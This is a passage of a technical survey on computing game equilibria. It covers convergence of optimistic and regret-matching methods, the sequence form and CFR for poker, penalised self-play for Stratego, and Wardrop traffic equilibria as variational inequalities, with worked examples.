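How bad this is depends on the measure of error. While x is near 1 and y rises from 0.07 towards one half, the profile is far from the equilibrium, but the gap is only δ(1 − y), because neither player can gain much by deviating. So the best profile in the first T rounds can have a small gap even if the last one does not. For 2×2 games with a unique interior equilibrium, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest gap so far falls at least as fast as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever δ is. This improves on the earlier bound of T^(−1/6). They also prove that no such guarantee exists for the divergence or the plain distance between probabilities, because in some games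 every profile up to round T is far from equilibrium by these measures.

### Playing the average instead

The average iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights is accurate to order (log d)/T even in these games. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a simple way for players to play it. Each player runs the algorithm privately, which produces strategies x¹, x², and so on, but in round t plays the average of the first t of them. The algorithm needs to know the payoffs uᵗ that the player's actions would have had against the opponents' private strategies, which nobody played. If all players follow the procedure and payoffs are linear, the payoffs ūᵗ that the player does observe are the average of u¹ to uᵗ. So the player can compute

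uᵗ = t·ūᵗ − (u¹ + … + uᵗ⁻¹)

and pass it on to the algorithm. The private strategies then evolve exactly as in ordinary play, and the last iterate of the new procedure is the average iterate of the old one.

In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and η = ½, the gap in round T is at most 2(ln d₁ + ln d₂)/T, where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of actions. If each player has a thousand actions, the gap is below 0.01 after about 2,800 rounds. Anchored gradient methods also reach order 1/T, but their known bounds grow as a power of the number of actions.

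The procedure requires payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy and in the joint strategy of the others, so it does not cover games with curved costs, where the extragradient method still converges. It also relies on the other players following it. Cai, Luo and their co-authors suggest that each player track their own regret and switch to a standard algorithm if that regret grows faster than log T, which cannot happen while everyone follows the procedure.

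### Guarantees for all games and guarantees for one game

In many matrix games, the error is also guaranteed to fall geometrically, by at least a fixed percentage per round. The percentage depends on the game. In the game with several stakes, the smallest stake determines it, and for optimistic multiplicative weights it depends on δ. Wei and co-authors proved such a rate for the optimistic gradient method in bilinear games on any polytope, but the number of rounds before it applies may be exponential in the dimension. Until then, the bound of order 1/√T is more informative.

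| Method | Iterate | Error after T rounds, all games | Error in one fixed matrix game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | last | 1/√T | geometric |
| Extragradient, optimistic gradient | average | 1/T | |
| Anchored gradient methods | last | 1/T | |
| Methods using p − 1 derivatives of F | last | T^(−(3p−1)/2) | |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | average | (log d)/T | |
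| Optimistic multiplicative weights | last | no bound that falls to zero | geometric, exponent of order e^(−1/δ) |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, 2×2 | best so far | 1/√T, up to logarithms | |
| The same, playing running averages | last | (log d)/T | |

The errors in the table are exploitability gaps, except that Lazarsfeld and colleagues state the geometric rate of optimistic multiplicative weights in terms of the divergence. The rows for multiplicative weights apply only to matrix games, and the two for its last and best iterates also assume a unique equilibrium that gives every action positive probability.

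Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, study a version of multiplicative weights that takes a trial step before each real step, as the extragradient method does. The trial step is long enough to come close to a best response, and the real step is short. They prove a geometric rate that again depends on the game. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as the optimistic gradient method and sometimes better, and old payoffs seem to lose their influence on it quickly. However, it no longer guarantees low regret. They leave open whether any such dynamics has a geometric rate that depends only on the number of actions.

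### Matrix games as linear programs

For someone who knows the whole matrix, neither small stakes nor an equilibrium near the edge is an obstacle in principle. Player 1's problem is to choose probabilities pᵢ and a number v so that v is as small as possible and

Σᵢ pᵢAᵢⱼ ≤ v for every column j.

This is a linear program whose optimal v is the value of the game, and its dual gives player 2's strategy. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's ellipsoid method already solved linear programs in polynomial time. But the number of arithmetic operations it needs grows with the number of digits in the data. One of the two big open problems of optimization was whether the number of operations could be bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone.

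On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that achieves this, which makes it strongly polynomial. A matrix game with d actions per player can therefore be solved exactly in a number of arithmetic operations that depends only on d, no matter how small δ or the smallest stake is. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists two related results. The first is a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games in which chance also moves and the players see everything that happens. The second is a family of polytopes in which some pairs of corners are joined only by extremely long paths along the edges. This rules out a polynomial bound for the textbook simplex method, which walks from corner to corner, though Huiberts points out that practical implementations work differently.

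The iterative methods remain useful because each round takes little computation and many applications need only modest accuracy. One round on a dense d×d matrix takes about 2d² multiplications, d² for each player's payoffs. By the bound for running averages, two players with a million actions each reach a gap of 0.01 in about 5,500 rounds. With a hundred million actions each, they would need only a third more rounds. The methods also apply to games with curved payoff functions, which are not linear programs, and they let each player work from their own payoffs without knowing the opponent's. A linear programming solver needs the constraints written out in some form, while an iterative method needs only a way to compute each action's payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

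## Poker and Stratego: zero-sum games given as trees

In poker, a player makes several decisions in a row without seeing the opponent's cards. Game theorists draw such a game as a tree whose branches are moves or deals of the cards and whose leaves give the payoffs. Any two-player zero-sum game of this kind is also a matrix game with one row or column for every complete plan of play, but the matrix is far too large to write down except in toy games. A change of variables shrinks the problem to about the size of the tree and keeps it monotone.

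### Three cards and 64 plans

The poker game that Harold Kuhn analysed in 1950 has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts 1 into the pot and receives one card. Player 1 checks or bets 1. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets 1, and after a bet player 1 folds or calls. A player who folds loses the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins it.

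Players cannot distinguish positions that differ only in the opponent's card, so they must use the same strategy at every position in such a group, called an information set. Player 1 has six information sets, one for each card at the first move and one for each card when facing a bet after a check. Player 2 also has six, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet. With two actions at each information set, each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, and the matrix has 4,096 entries. Each additional information set multiplies the number of pure strategies. Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 288 information sets. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts its number of pure strategies at more than 10⁸⁶.

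A behavioural strategy is a much shorter description that gives only the probability of each action at each information set. Kuhn proved that players who remember everything they knew and did can do just as well with behavioural strategies. In Kuhn poker, such a strategy takes six numbers per player. But a player's cost function is no longer convex in their own strategy. If player 1 bets a jack with probability b and, after checking, calls with probability c, then the probability of checking and then calling is (1 − b)c, which is neither convex nor concave in b and c. A solution of the variational inequality in these variables therefore need not be an equilibrium.

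### The sequence form

The remedy is to give each such product a variable of its own. For player 1's jack, the variables are the probabilities of four sequences of actions, and they satisfy

x(bet) + x(check) = 1 and x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

Each player has four sequences for each of the three cards, plus the empty sequence, whose probability is always 1. That makes 13 variables. The linear equations and the condition that no variable is negative define a polytope. Dividing x(check, call) by x(check) gives back the probability of calling.

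Each leaf of the tree determines one sequence for each player. The expected payment from player 1 to player 2 is therefore xᵀAy, where each leaf contributes one entry to A: its payment times the probability of the deal. Kuhn poker has six deals and five ways to finish a hand, so A is a 13×13 matrix with 30 nonzero entries. The game operator is

F(x, y) = (Ay, −Aᵀx),

just as in a matrix game. Its Jacobian is antisymmetric, so the variational inequality is monotone, and the only change is that two polytopes replace the two simplices. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, showed that this sequence form leads to a linear program whose size is linear in the size of the tree. Farina (2023), in *Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games*, compares it with pure strategies, which are exponentially numerous, and behavioural strategies,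 which make the problem nonconvex. The sequence form has neither drawback.

In Kuhn poker, player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy. With a king, player 2 always bets or calls. With a queen, player 2 checks if possible and calls a bet one time in three. With a jack, player 2 never calls but bets after a check one time in three. Player 1 has a range of equilibrium strategies, one for each α between 0 and 1/3. Player 1 bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and always checks a queen. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, player 1 folds a jack, calls with a queen with probability α + 1/3, and always calls with a king. Because player 1 bets a king three times as often as a jack, player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding with a queen. Calling wins 2 with probability 1/4 and loses 2 with probability 3/4, an average loss of 1, and folding also loses 1.

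The value is easiest to compute at α = 0, where player 1 always checks first. Player 1's average payoffs in the six deals, with player 1's card listed first, are then −1 (jack against queen), −1 (jack against king), 2/3 (queen against jack), −4/3 (queen against king), 4/3 (king against jack) and 1 (king against queen). These sum to −1/3, and each deal has probability 1/6, so player 1 loses 1/18 per hand. All of player 1's sequence probabilities depend linearly on α, so the equilibria form a line segment, which fits the general result that a monotone game has a convex set of equilibria.

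### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced another method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). CFR puts a small learner at every information set, and each learner reduces its own regret. Both players start by giving equal probability to every action available at each information set, and each round has three steps.

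1. For each information set I and action a, compute the counterfactual value v(I, a). For every position in I, multiply the probability that chance and the opponent lead there by the player's expected payoff from taking a and following the current strategy afterwards. Then add up these products.
2. Subtract the average of v(I, ·) under the current strategy. The result is the regret for not having played a, and the learner adds it to a running total R(I, a).
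3. In the next round, play each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, play all actions with equal probability. This rule is called regret matching.

Suppose player 1 has a queen, has checked, and faces a bet. Player 2 holds a jack or a king, and each of these two deals has probability 1/6. In the first round, player 2 bets half the time, so each position has weight 1/12. Folding loses 1 in both positions, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 to the king, for a value of 0. The current strategy is worth −1/12, so the regrets are 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Player 1 therefore always calls in the second round.

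The weights leave out player 1's own probability of checking. The reason is an identity that compares any new strategy σ′ of one player with the current strategy σ, while the opponent's strategy stays the same:

u(σ′) − u(σ) = Σ_I ρ′(I) Σ_a [σ′(I, a) − σ(I, a)] v(I, a).

Here u is the player's expected payoff and ρ′(I) is the probability that the player's own choices under σ′ lead to I, so the player's own probabilities enter only through the new strategy. Because ρ′(I) is at most 1, summing the identity over all rounds shows that the player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. The total regret is therefore low if every local learner has low regret.

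Regret matching does well for a geometric reason. Let R⁺ be the vector of positive regret totals at an information set. The strategy is proportional to R⁺, so the new regrets g, which average to zero under the strategy, are perpendicular to R⁺. By Pythagoras, the squared length of R⁺ grows by at most ‖g‖² per round. After T rounds the length is therefore of order √T, and the average regret is of order 1/√T. Zinkevich and colleagues' bound for each player's overall regret is

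Δ·n·√(m/T),

where Δ is the range of payoffs, n is the player's number of information sets and m is the largest number of actions at any of them.

The average strategies are then close to equilibrium, as in matching pennies, if we weight each round's strategy at I by the probability that the player's own choices led to I in that round. This is the same as averaging the sequence-form vectors and converting the result back into behavioural strategies.

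### Worse bounds, better results

For Kuhn poker, Δ = 4, n = 6 and m = 2, so the exploitability gap of the average is at most about 68/√T. This bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 46 million rounds. The average iterate of the extragradient method on the sequence form converges at a rate of order 1/T, so in theory it should be much faster in the long run.

In practice CFR became the standard method. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) describes a decades-old gap between theory and practice: gradient-type methods have had a 1/T rate since the early 2000s, but CFR and its variants work best in practice. This is partly because CFR has no step size to tune and avoids projecting onto the polytope in each round, which would mean solving a quadratic program over the whole tree. Its memory grows linearly with the number of information sets, while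 efficient linear-programming methods need memory that grows quadratically. Bowling and colleagues add that a leading gradient-type method, Nesterov's excessive gap technique, was too inflexible for many competitors in the annual computer poker competition because it did not combine well with random sampling of the tree.

Sampling made a large difference in the first experiments. Zinkevich and colleagues simplified two-player limit Texas hold'em to 1.65 × 10¹² game states by grouping similar hands. They sampled the cards in every round, so the program visited only 18,496 states per round. After 200 million rounds, it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, yet within the simplified game its strategy would have lost less than 0.013 small bets per hand to a perfect opponent, compared with 0.75 for always folding.

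CFR is also directly connected to variational inequalities. If we set σ′ in the identity above to each player's equilibrium strategy and add the identities for both players, the left-hand side cannot be negative, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees each player at least the value of the game. The right-hand side has the form of Minty's inequality, with each information set treated as a separate player and weighted by ρ*(I). These weights resemble Rosen's weights for players. They are all positive if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, and under that condition *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* proves constant regret and a rate of 1/√T for the iterates of a modified CFR.

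### Heads-up limit hold'em

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.38 × 10¹³ after removing symmetries. Bowling and colleagues solved it almost exactly with CFR+, Oskari Tammelin's variant of counterfactual regret minimization. CFR+ goes through the whole tree in every iteration and resets negative regret totals to zero.

The second round of Kuhn poker shows why the reset helps. If both players update at the same time, player 2 bets with every card, so each position that player 1 can face with a queen has weight 1/6. Player 1 calls, and folding would have been worse by 1/3. Under plain CFR the total for folding falls to −5/12, while CFR+ keeps it at zero. Now suppose player 2 stops bluffing and bets only with a king. Folding then gains 1/6 per round. Under plain CFR, player 1 keeps calling for three rounds, until the total for folding turns positive. Under CFR+,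 player 1 folds two thirds of the time after one round. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin et al.) proves that CFR+ also converges and keeps regret low.

The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. Compression reduced the storage from 262 terabytes to 11, and each of the 1,579 rounds took about an hour. After 68.5 days the strategy, called Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is how much it would lose on average to a perfect opponent, beyond the value of the game. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play is too short to distinguish such a small loss from luck. A person who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands, too few to establish a loss of 1 thousandth with 95% confidence. The result also shows that the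 dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand under optimal play.

| Game | Year | Information sets | Method | Exploitability, thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, full game | 2014 | 1.38 × 10¹³ | CFR+ | 0.986 |
| Limit hold'em, simplified | 2007 | 5.73 × 10⁷ | CFR with sampling | 2.2 within the simplified game |
| Rhode Island hold'em | 2005 | 3.94 × 10⁶ | sequence-form linear program | solved |

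Exploitability within a simplified game can be misleading, because a real opponent isn't limited to the strategies that game allows. Match results are not a reliable guide either. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier poker program, lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 predecessor did (18.9 against 22.5 thousandths per hand), but it was more exploitable (441 against 267).

### Why the last iterate can converge

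Bowling and colleagues used the last iterate of CFR+ instead of the average strategy. They had noticed that the exploitability of CFR+'s current strategy regularly fell towards zero, and in their run the average was more exploitable than the last iterate. Using the last iterate also saves memory, because the program doesn't need to store a second copy of the strategy. But no theorem justified this choice, and regret matching with the reset to zero can cycle forever even in a 3×3 matrix game.

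*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, September 2026) explains the convergence of a newer variant called IREG-PRM+. Like the extragradient method, IREG-PRM+ takes a trial step. Each player first predicts the payoffs from the opponent's stored strategy and adds them to the regret vector. The player then subtracts the same number from every entry, chosen so that the positive part of the vector keeps its previous length. This positive part determines the strategy for the round. Afterwards the player corrects the regrets by the difference between the actual and predicted payoffs and resets negative entries to zero. The method is called scale-invariant because multiplying all payoffs by a constant does not change the strategies.

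The effective step size is proportional to 1/N, where N is the length of the regret vector, because payoffs of a given size change the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Li and Huang prove that N converges to a finite limit. As with ordinary regret matching, the correction g is perpendicular to the vector that determines the strategy, so N² grows by at most ‖g‖² per round. The correction is small when the opponent has moved little between the trial step and the real one. The squares of these moves, summed over all rounds, are at most a constant multiple of N₁ + N₂, the sum of the two players' lengths. Therefore N₁² + N₂² is at most a constant plus a constant multiple of N₁ + N₂, so the lengths are bounded. Since they also never decrease, they converge, and so does the step size.

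After that, the method behaves like the extragradient method with a fixed step η. Close to a unique equilibrium, actions the equilibrium does not use disappear after one round. Let B be the payoff matrix of the remaining actions minus the value of the game. The error has one component for each singular value σ of B, and each round multiplies that component by the same factor as an extragradient round in matching pennies with stake σ. The last iterate therefore converges geometrically if η times the largest singular value is below 1. If the product is above 1, the limit is unstable, so a small disturbance normally drives the strategies away from it. Li and Huang expect the regret vectors then to grow and the step to shrink until the product is below 1, and all 240 of their perturbed runs ended that way.

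Li and Huang prove that the last iterate converges to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. The geometric rate holds only near the limit and requires both a unique equilibrium and the step-size condition. Because this rate depends on the game, it doesn't contradict the earlier result that methods with a full memory of past losses have no uniform last-iterate rate. Of 216 random games, the computation resolved the limit in 184. The condition held in all 184, and the median ratio of predicted to measured rate was 1.000. The theorems do not cover game trees. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, Li and Huang tested only whether the growth of the regret vectors tracks the exploitability gap, which it does closely. Solvers could use this growth to monitor progress between computationally intensive calculations of the gap itself.

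*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026), a follow-up from November, analyzes a version that uses the previous round's payoffs as its prediction, so it evaluates payoffs only once per round. The limit on η times the largest singular value is 1/√3, the same as for the optimistic method in matching pennies. If the players take turns updating, the limit rises to 2/3, and for small steps convergence takes about half as many rounds.

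### A penalty with a moving reference

Stratego is much too large for a table of regrets. Neural networks can represent strategies for such games, but averaging the strategies of many networks is difficult, so the last iterate itself has to converge. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) first prove that the cycling in matching pennies also occurs in game trees whose equilibrium gives every action positive probability. They then change the payoffs to stop the cycling.

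In a matrix game, each player i pays a penalty for departing from a reference strategy μᵢ, equal to η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(πᵢ, μᵢ). The opponent receives it, so the game remains zero-sum. The penalised game has a unique equilibrium, at which

πᵢ(a) ∝ μᵢ(a)·e^(Qᵢ(a)/η),

where Qᵢ(a) is the unpenalised payoff of action a against the opponent's strategy. Multiplicative weights in continuous time now converges to this equilibrium, and the divergence from it falls at least as fast as e^(−ηt). But the penalty also pulls the equilibrium towards the reference. A larger η gives faster convergence and a larger bias.

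Perolat and colleagues remove the bias by solving the penalised game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. This is the proximal point method with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of squared distance. The proof also has the same form. It shows that in each repetition, the divergence of the current strategies from any equilibrium falls by at least the divergence between the new and the old strategies.

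The next table shows the procedure applied to matching pennies with η = 0.2. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and both reference strategies initially play heads 99.9% of the time.

| Penalised games solved | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
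| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In a game tree, the players incur a penalty at every decision. One version divides the penalty by the probability that chance and the other players lead to that position. This version works in all monotone games and converges at the full rate e^(−ηt), but the division makes the penalty hard to estimate from sampled games. For zero-sum games, Perolat and colleagues give a version without the division, whose guaranteed rate is lower if play rarely reaches some positions.

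They prove that the repeated procedure converges to an equilibrium in every monotone game whose equilibria all give every action positive probability. They conjecture that the positive-probability condition is unnecessary. Kuhn poker doesn't meet this condition, since player 2 never folds a king, but the procedure still worked in their experiments on it. The proof also assumes that a table stores a separate strategy for each information set and that each penalised game is solved exactly.

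### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, whereas a hold'em player has 1,326 possible hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) puts the size of the game tree at 10⁵³⁵. It uses the moving reference to train a program called DeepNash.

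DeepNash plays against itself, and one neural network chooses both the initial arrangement of the pieces and the moves. At every turn, the training program subtracts the penalty from the reward of the player who moves and adds it to the opponent's. It estimates the value of each action from the sampled games and adjusts the network towards the better actions. After a fixed number of updates, the current network becomes the new reference, and the old penalty is gradually replaced by the new one. Because the network gives every legal move some chance, it would occasionally make an obvious mistake, so further training steps and filters remove very unlikely moves. DeepNash does not search ahead during play.

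In April 2022 DeepNash played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website and won 42. This put it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs.

These results do not show how close DeepNash is to an equilibrium. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks. With a network, an update for one position also changes the strategy at others, and each penalised game is solved only approximately. Bowling and colleagues measured exploitability in poker, but no one can measure DeepNash's this way because computing a best response in Stratego is intractable.

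*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger program, Ataraxos, which reduces the bias differently. For moves, the reference stays fixed at a simple random strategy, while the penalty and the size of the updates both shrink during training. One reason to shrink them together comes from the four-firm market, where gradient play is safe for steps below 2μ/L². Here the penalty supplies the strong monotonicity, μ, so a smaller penalty lowers that limit. If the penalty shrank too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

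Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches during play. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move from many of these guesses. It then makes one more penalised update for the current decision. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could adapt between games, while the program's strategy stayed fixed. The main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week, at roughly 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost.

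## Road traffic: many small players whose costs interact

Transport planners predict the effect of a new road or a toll with a model in which drivers choose their own routes. This is a game because every driver adds to the congestion for the others. In a large city it has more than a million players, each with almost no influence, so the model tracks flows of traffic instead of individual drivers. Its operator maps these flows to the travel times on the roads. Whether the operator is monotone depends on how strongly traffic on one road delays traffic on another.

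### Wardrop's condition as a variational inequality

In 1952, John Wardrop stated the equilibrium condition that all routes drivers use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. *Network Economics* (Nagurney, 2009) gives this as the first of Wardrop's two principles.

Take a network of links, which are stretches of road between junctions, and fix the demand for trips between each origin and destination. Let hₚ be the flow on route p, and let xₐ be the flow on link a, the sum of the flows on all routes that use it. The travel time tₐ(x) may depend on the flows on all links, and a route's time Cₚ is the sum of its links' times. At a Wardrop equilibrium, each origin–destination pair has a time λ such that

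Cₚ = λ if hₚ > 0, and Cₚ ≥ λ if hₚ = 0.

Compare this with any other assignment h′ that meets the same demand. For every route, (Cₚ − λ)(h′ₚ − hₚ) ≥ 0, because the first factor is zero on used routes and neither factor is negative on unused ones. In the sum over all routes of one pair, λ cancels, since both assignments carry the same number of trips. Adding up all pairs and splitting each route's time into link times gives

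⟨t(x), x′ − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible link flow x′.

The converse follows from moving a little traffic from a used route p to another route q for the same trip. The inequality then gives C_q ≥ C_p, so no alternative is quicker. *Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Nagurney, 2014) proves both directions in a model where demand may also vary. *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) interprets the inequality to mean that if all travel times stayed at their current values, no reassignment of drivers could reduce total travel time.

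Suppose 10 units of traffic can take either of two roads, with times

t₁ = 10 + 2x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = 15 + 2x₂.

Traffic on road 2 delays traffic on road 1, but not the other way round. Substituting x₂ = 10 − x₁ gives t₁ − t₂ = 3x₁ − 15, so the only equilibrium is an even split, with a time of 25 on both roads.

### How it relates to Nash equilibrium

A driver who picks a route at random has an expected travel time that is linear in the route probabilities. If the driver's own car doesn't change the travel times, the gradient of that expected time is the list of route times, so the operator here contains no derivatives. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves that, with a continuum of drivers, Wardrop's condition holds exactly when almost no driver can gain by switching.

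Players who are not negligible behave differently because they take into account the delays their own vehicles cause one another. Suppose n delivery firms share the 10 units equally, and each minimises the total time of its own vehicles. When all firms split their traffic in the same way, the Nash equilibrium puts 5 + 5/(3(n + 1)) units on road 1, which is 5.83 with one firm, 5.15 with ten and 5.02 with a hundred. A single firm minimises the average time of all traffic, which is Wardrop's second principle, and lowers it from 25 to 24.8.

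*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) bounds the distance between the two kinds of equilibrium by a decreasing function of the number of players. But a large number of players is not enough, because each player's effect on congestion must also vanish, as *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) stresses. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) studies two ways this can happen. If the players' weights shrink to zero, the flows at Nash equilibria converge to the set of Wardrop equilibria. If the players keep their full weight but each travels with an ever smaller probability, the flows stay random and approach a Poisson distribution whose mean is the Wardrop equilibrium of a game with adjusted costs.

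### When one convex function is enough

In the simplest model, each link's time rises with its own flow and depends on nothing else. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten showed in 1956 that the equilibrium then minimises

B(x) = Σₐ ∫₀^(xₐ) tₐ(s) ds

over the feasible flows. The gradient of B is the vector of link times, and B is convex because these times increase. Traffic of this kind is therefore a monotone potential game. If road 2 no longer delays road 1 in the example, B is 10x₁ + x₁² + 15x₂ + x₂². Its minimum puts 6.25 units on road 1 and 3.75 on road 2, with a time of 22.5 on each.

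If travel times strictly increase with flow, the link flows are unique, though the route flows may not be. Suppose a trip passes two forks in a row and half the traffic goes left at each. The link flows are the same whether the drivers who went left at the first fork go left or right at the second.

B differs from the total travel time, and one can fall while the other rises. In a 1968 example by Dietrich Braess, which Nagurney works through, 6 units of traffic split evenly between two routes and every trip takes 83. A new link then creates a third route. At the new equilibrium, each of the three routes carries 2 units and every trip takes 92. The new link lowers the minimum of B from 399 to 386 but raises the total travel time from 498 to 552.

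### Roads that affect each other unequally

When links interact, a function with gradient t exists only if an extra vehicle on link a delays link b exactly as much as an extra vehicle on b delays a. In the two-road example, these effects are 0 and 1. Adding up the travel times as the flows grow from (0, 0) to (5, 5) gives 175 if road 1 fills first and 200 if road 2 does, so the sum is not a function of the flows alone.

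With two roads and a fixed total, this does no harm, because the feasible flows lie on a line and the difference t₁ − t₂ can be integrated along it. Three roads are enough for the problem to matter. Let 30 units of traffic choose among three roads, each of which is delayed by traffic on the next one round:

t₁ = 10 + x₁ + 1.5x₂, t₂ = 10 + x₂ + 1.5x₃, t₃ = 10 + x₃ + 1.5x₁.

The symmetric part of the Jacobian has eigenvalues 2.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the operator is strongly monotone and the even split is the only equilibrium. But these travel times are not the gradient of any function, even when restricted to feasible flows.

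Delays at junctions in towns usually depend on the traffic on intersecting roads, and Smith (1979), in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, developed a theory for such cases. Dafermos (1980), in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, recognised Smith's condition as a variational inequality. She used the theory of variational inequalities to prove that an equilibrium exists, construct an algorithm and estimate how fast it converges.

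### A potential that is not convex

Symmetric effects guarantee a potential but not monotonicity. Suppose the times for the 10 units are

t₁ = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and t₂ = 5x₁ + 2x₂.

Now t₁ − t₂ = 30 − 6x₁. The even split is an equilibrium, with a time of 35 on both roads. Putting all traffic on road 1 is also an equilibrium, because road 1 then takes 20 and the empty road would take 50. The same holds for putting all traffic on road 2.

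The potential is x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + x₂², which equals 100 + 30x₁ − 3x₁² along the feasible line. It is largest at the even split and smallest at the two ends. The Jacobian has eigenvalues 7 and −3, and the eigenvector for −3 shifts traffic from one road to the other, so monotonicity fails. The weaker Minty condition also fails, because the equilibria at the two ends, used as test points, each rule out every candidate except themselves.

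In *A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence*, Patil (2023) gives an example with the same three equilibria and notes that the stable ones are the minima of the potential. The even split is unstable because if a few drivers switch to road 1, it becomes the quicker road and more drivers follow. Every travel time in this example rises with every flow, but the example is not monotone. Boyles and colleagues warn that students often expect monotonicity in such cases.

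### Algorithms and their conditions

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm is the classical method for the symmetric case. In each round it holds the travel times fixed and finds the flow y that would result if everyone took the quickest route. It then moves from the current flow x towards y, stopping where the convex function is smallest. Magnanti and Perakis (1993) point out in *On the Convergence of Classical Variational Inequality Algorithms* that the first step splits into separate shortest-path problems, one for each origin and destination. The program needs no list of all routes and stores only x and y. But each move is towards a corner of the feasible set, so the path zigzags near the equilibrium and progress slows.

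Ignashin, Yarmoshik and Raigorodskii (2025), in *Stochastic Origin Frank-Wolfe for traffic assignment*, reduce the work per round by updating the traffic from randomly chosen origins. Their method clearly outperforms the classical one on large networks, but has less of an advantage on small ones.

Without a potential, Frank–Wolfe has no function to minimise, but projection, which is gradient play applied to travel times, does not need one. Projection converges for a small enough step size η if t is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, by the same contraction argument as in the Cournot market. In the two-road example, each step moves η(t₁ − t₂)/2 units from road 1 to road 2. With η = 0.4, the deviation from the even split shrinks by 60% per step.

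Real travel-time functions are often not strongly monotone. *A unified software framework for solving traffic assignment problems* (Ugirumurera, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) gives the most widely used formula, which multiplies the time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15(x/c)⁴, where x is the traffic flow and c is the road's capacity. The delay is 15% at capacity but less than 1% at half capacity, and its slope is zero on an empty road. Magnanti and Perakis therefore assume only cocoercivity, which they call f-monotonicity and which even constant travel times satisfy. If the link times are cocoercive, so are the route times, and the algorithm can then project onto the set of route flows, where projection is much easier to compute. Magnanti and Perakis prove that the average of the iterates converges to an equilibrium.

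Diagonalisation reduces the problem to the simple model by fixing the effect of every other link at its current value, so that each link's travel time depends only on its own flow. It then minimises the resulting function B, updates the fixed values and repeats. In the two-road example, each round changes x₁ to (15 + x₁)/4. If all traffic starts on road 1, the flow there goes from 10 to 6.25, then 5.31, then 5.08.

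Diagonalisation requires the cross-effects to be weak. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the links' own slopes and N the matrix of cross-effects. When t is linear, the sufficient condition used by Dafermos is that D^(−1/2) N D^(−1/2) has norm below 1. The norm is ½ in the two-road example and 1.5 in the three-road example, where diagonalisation overshoots as simultaneous best replies did among four firms. Flows of 11, 10 and 9 on the three roads become 10, 11.5 and 8.5 after one round, and the distance to equilibrium keeps growing by half each round until a road is empty.

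Projection converges on the three roads, but even with the best step size it reduces the distance to the equilibrium by only 2% per round, because the cyclic interaction mostly turns the flows around the equilibrium. The extragradient method corrects for this turning, as it did in matching pennies, and with η = ½ it reduces the distance by 32% per round.

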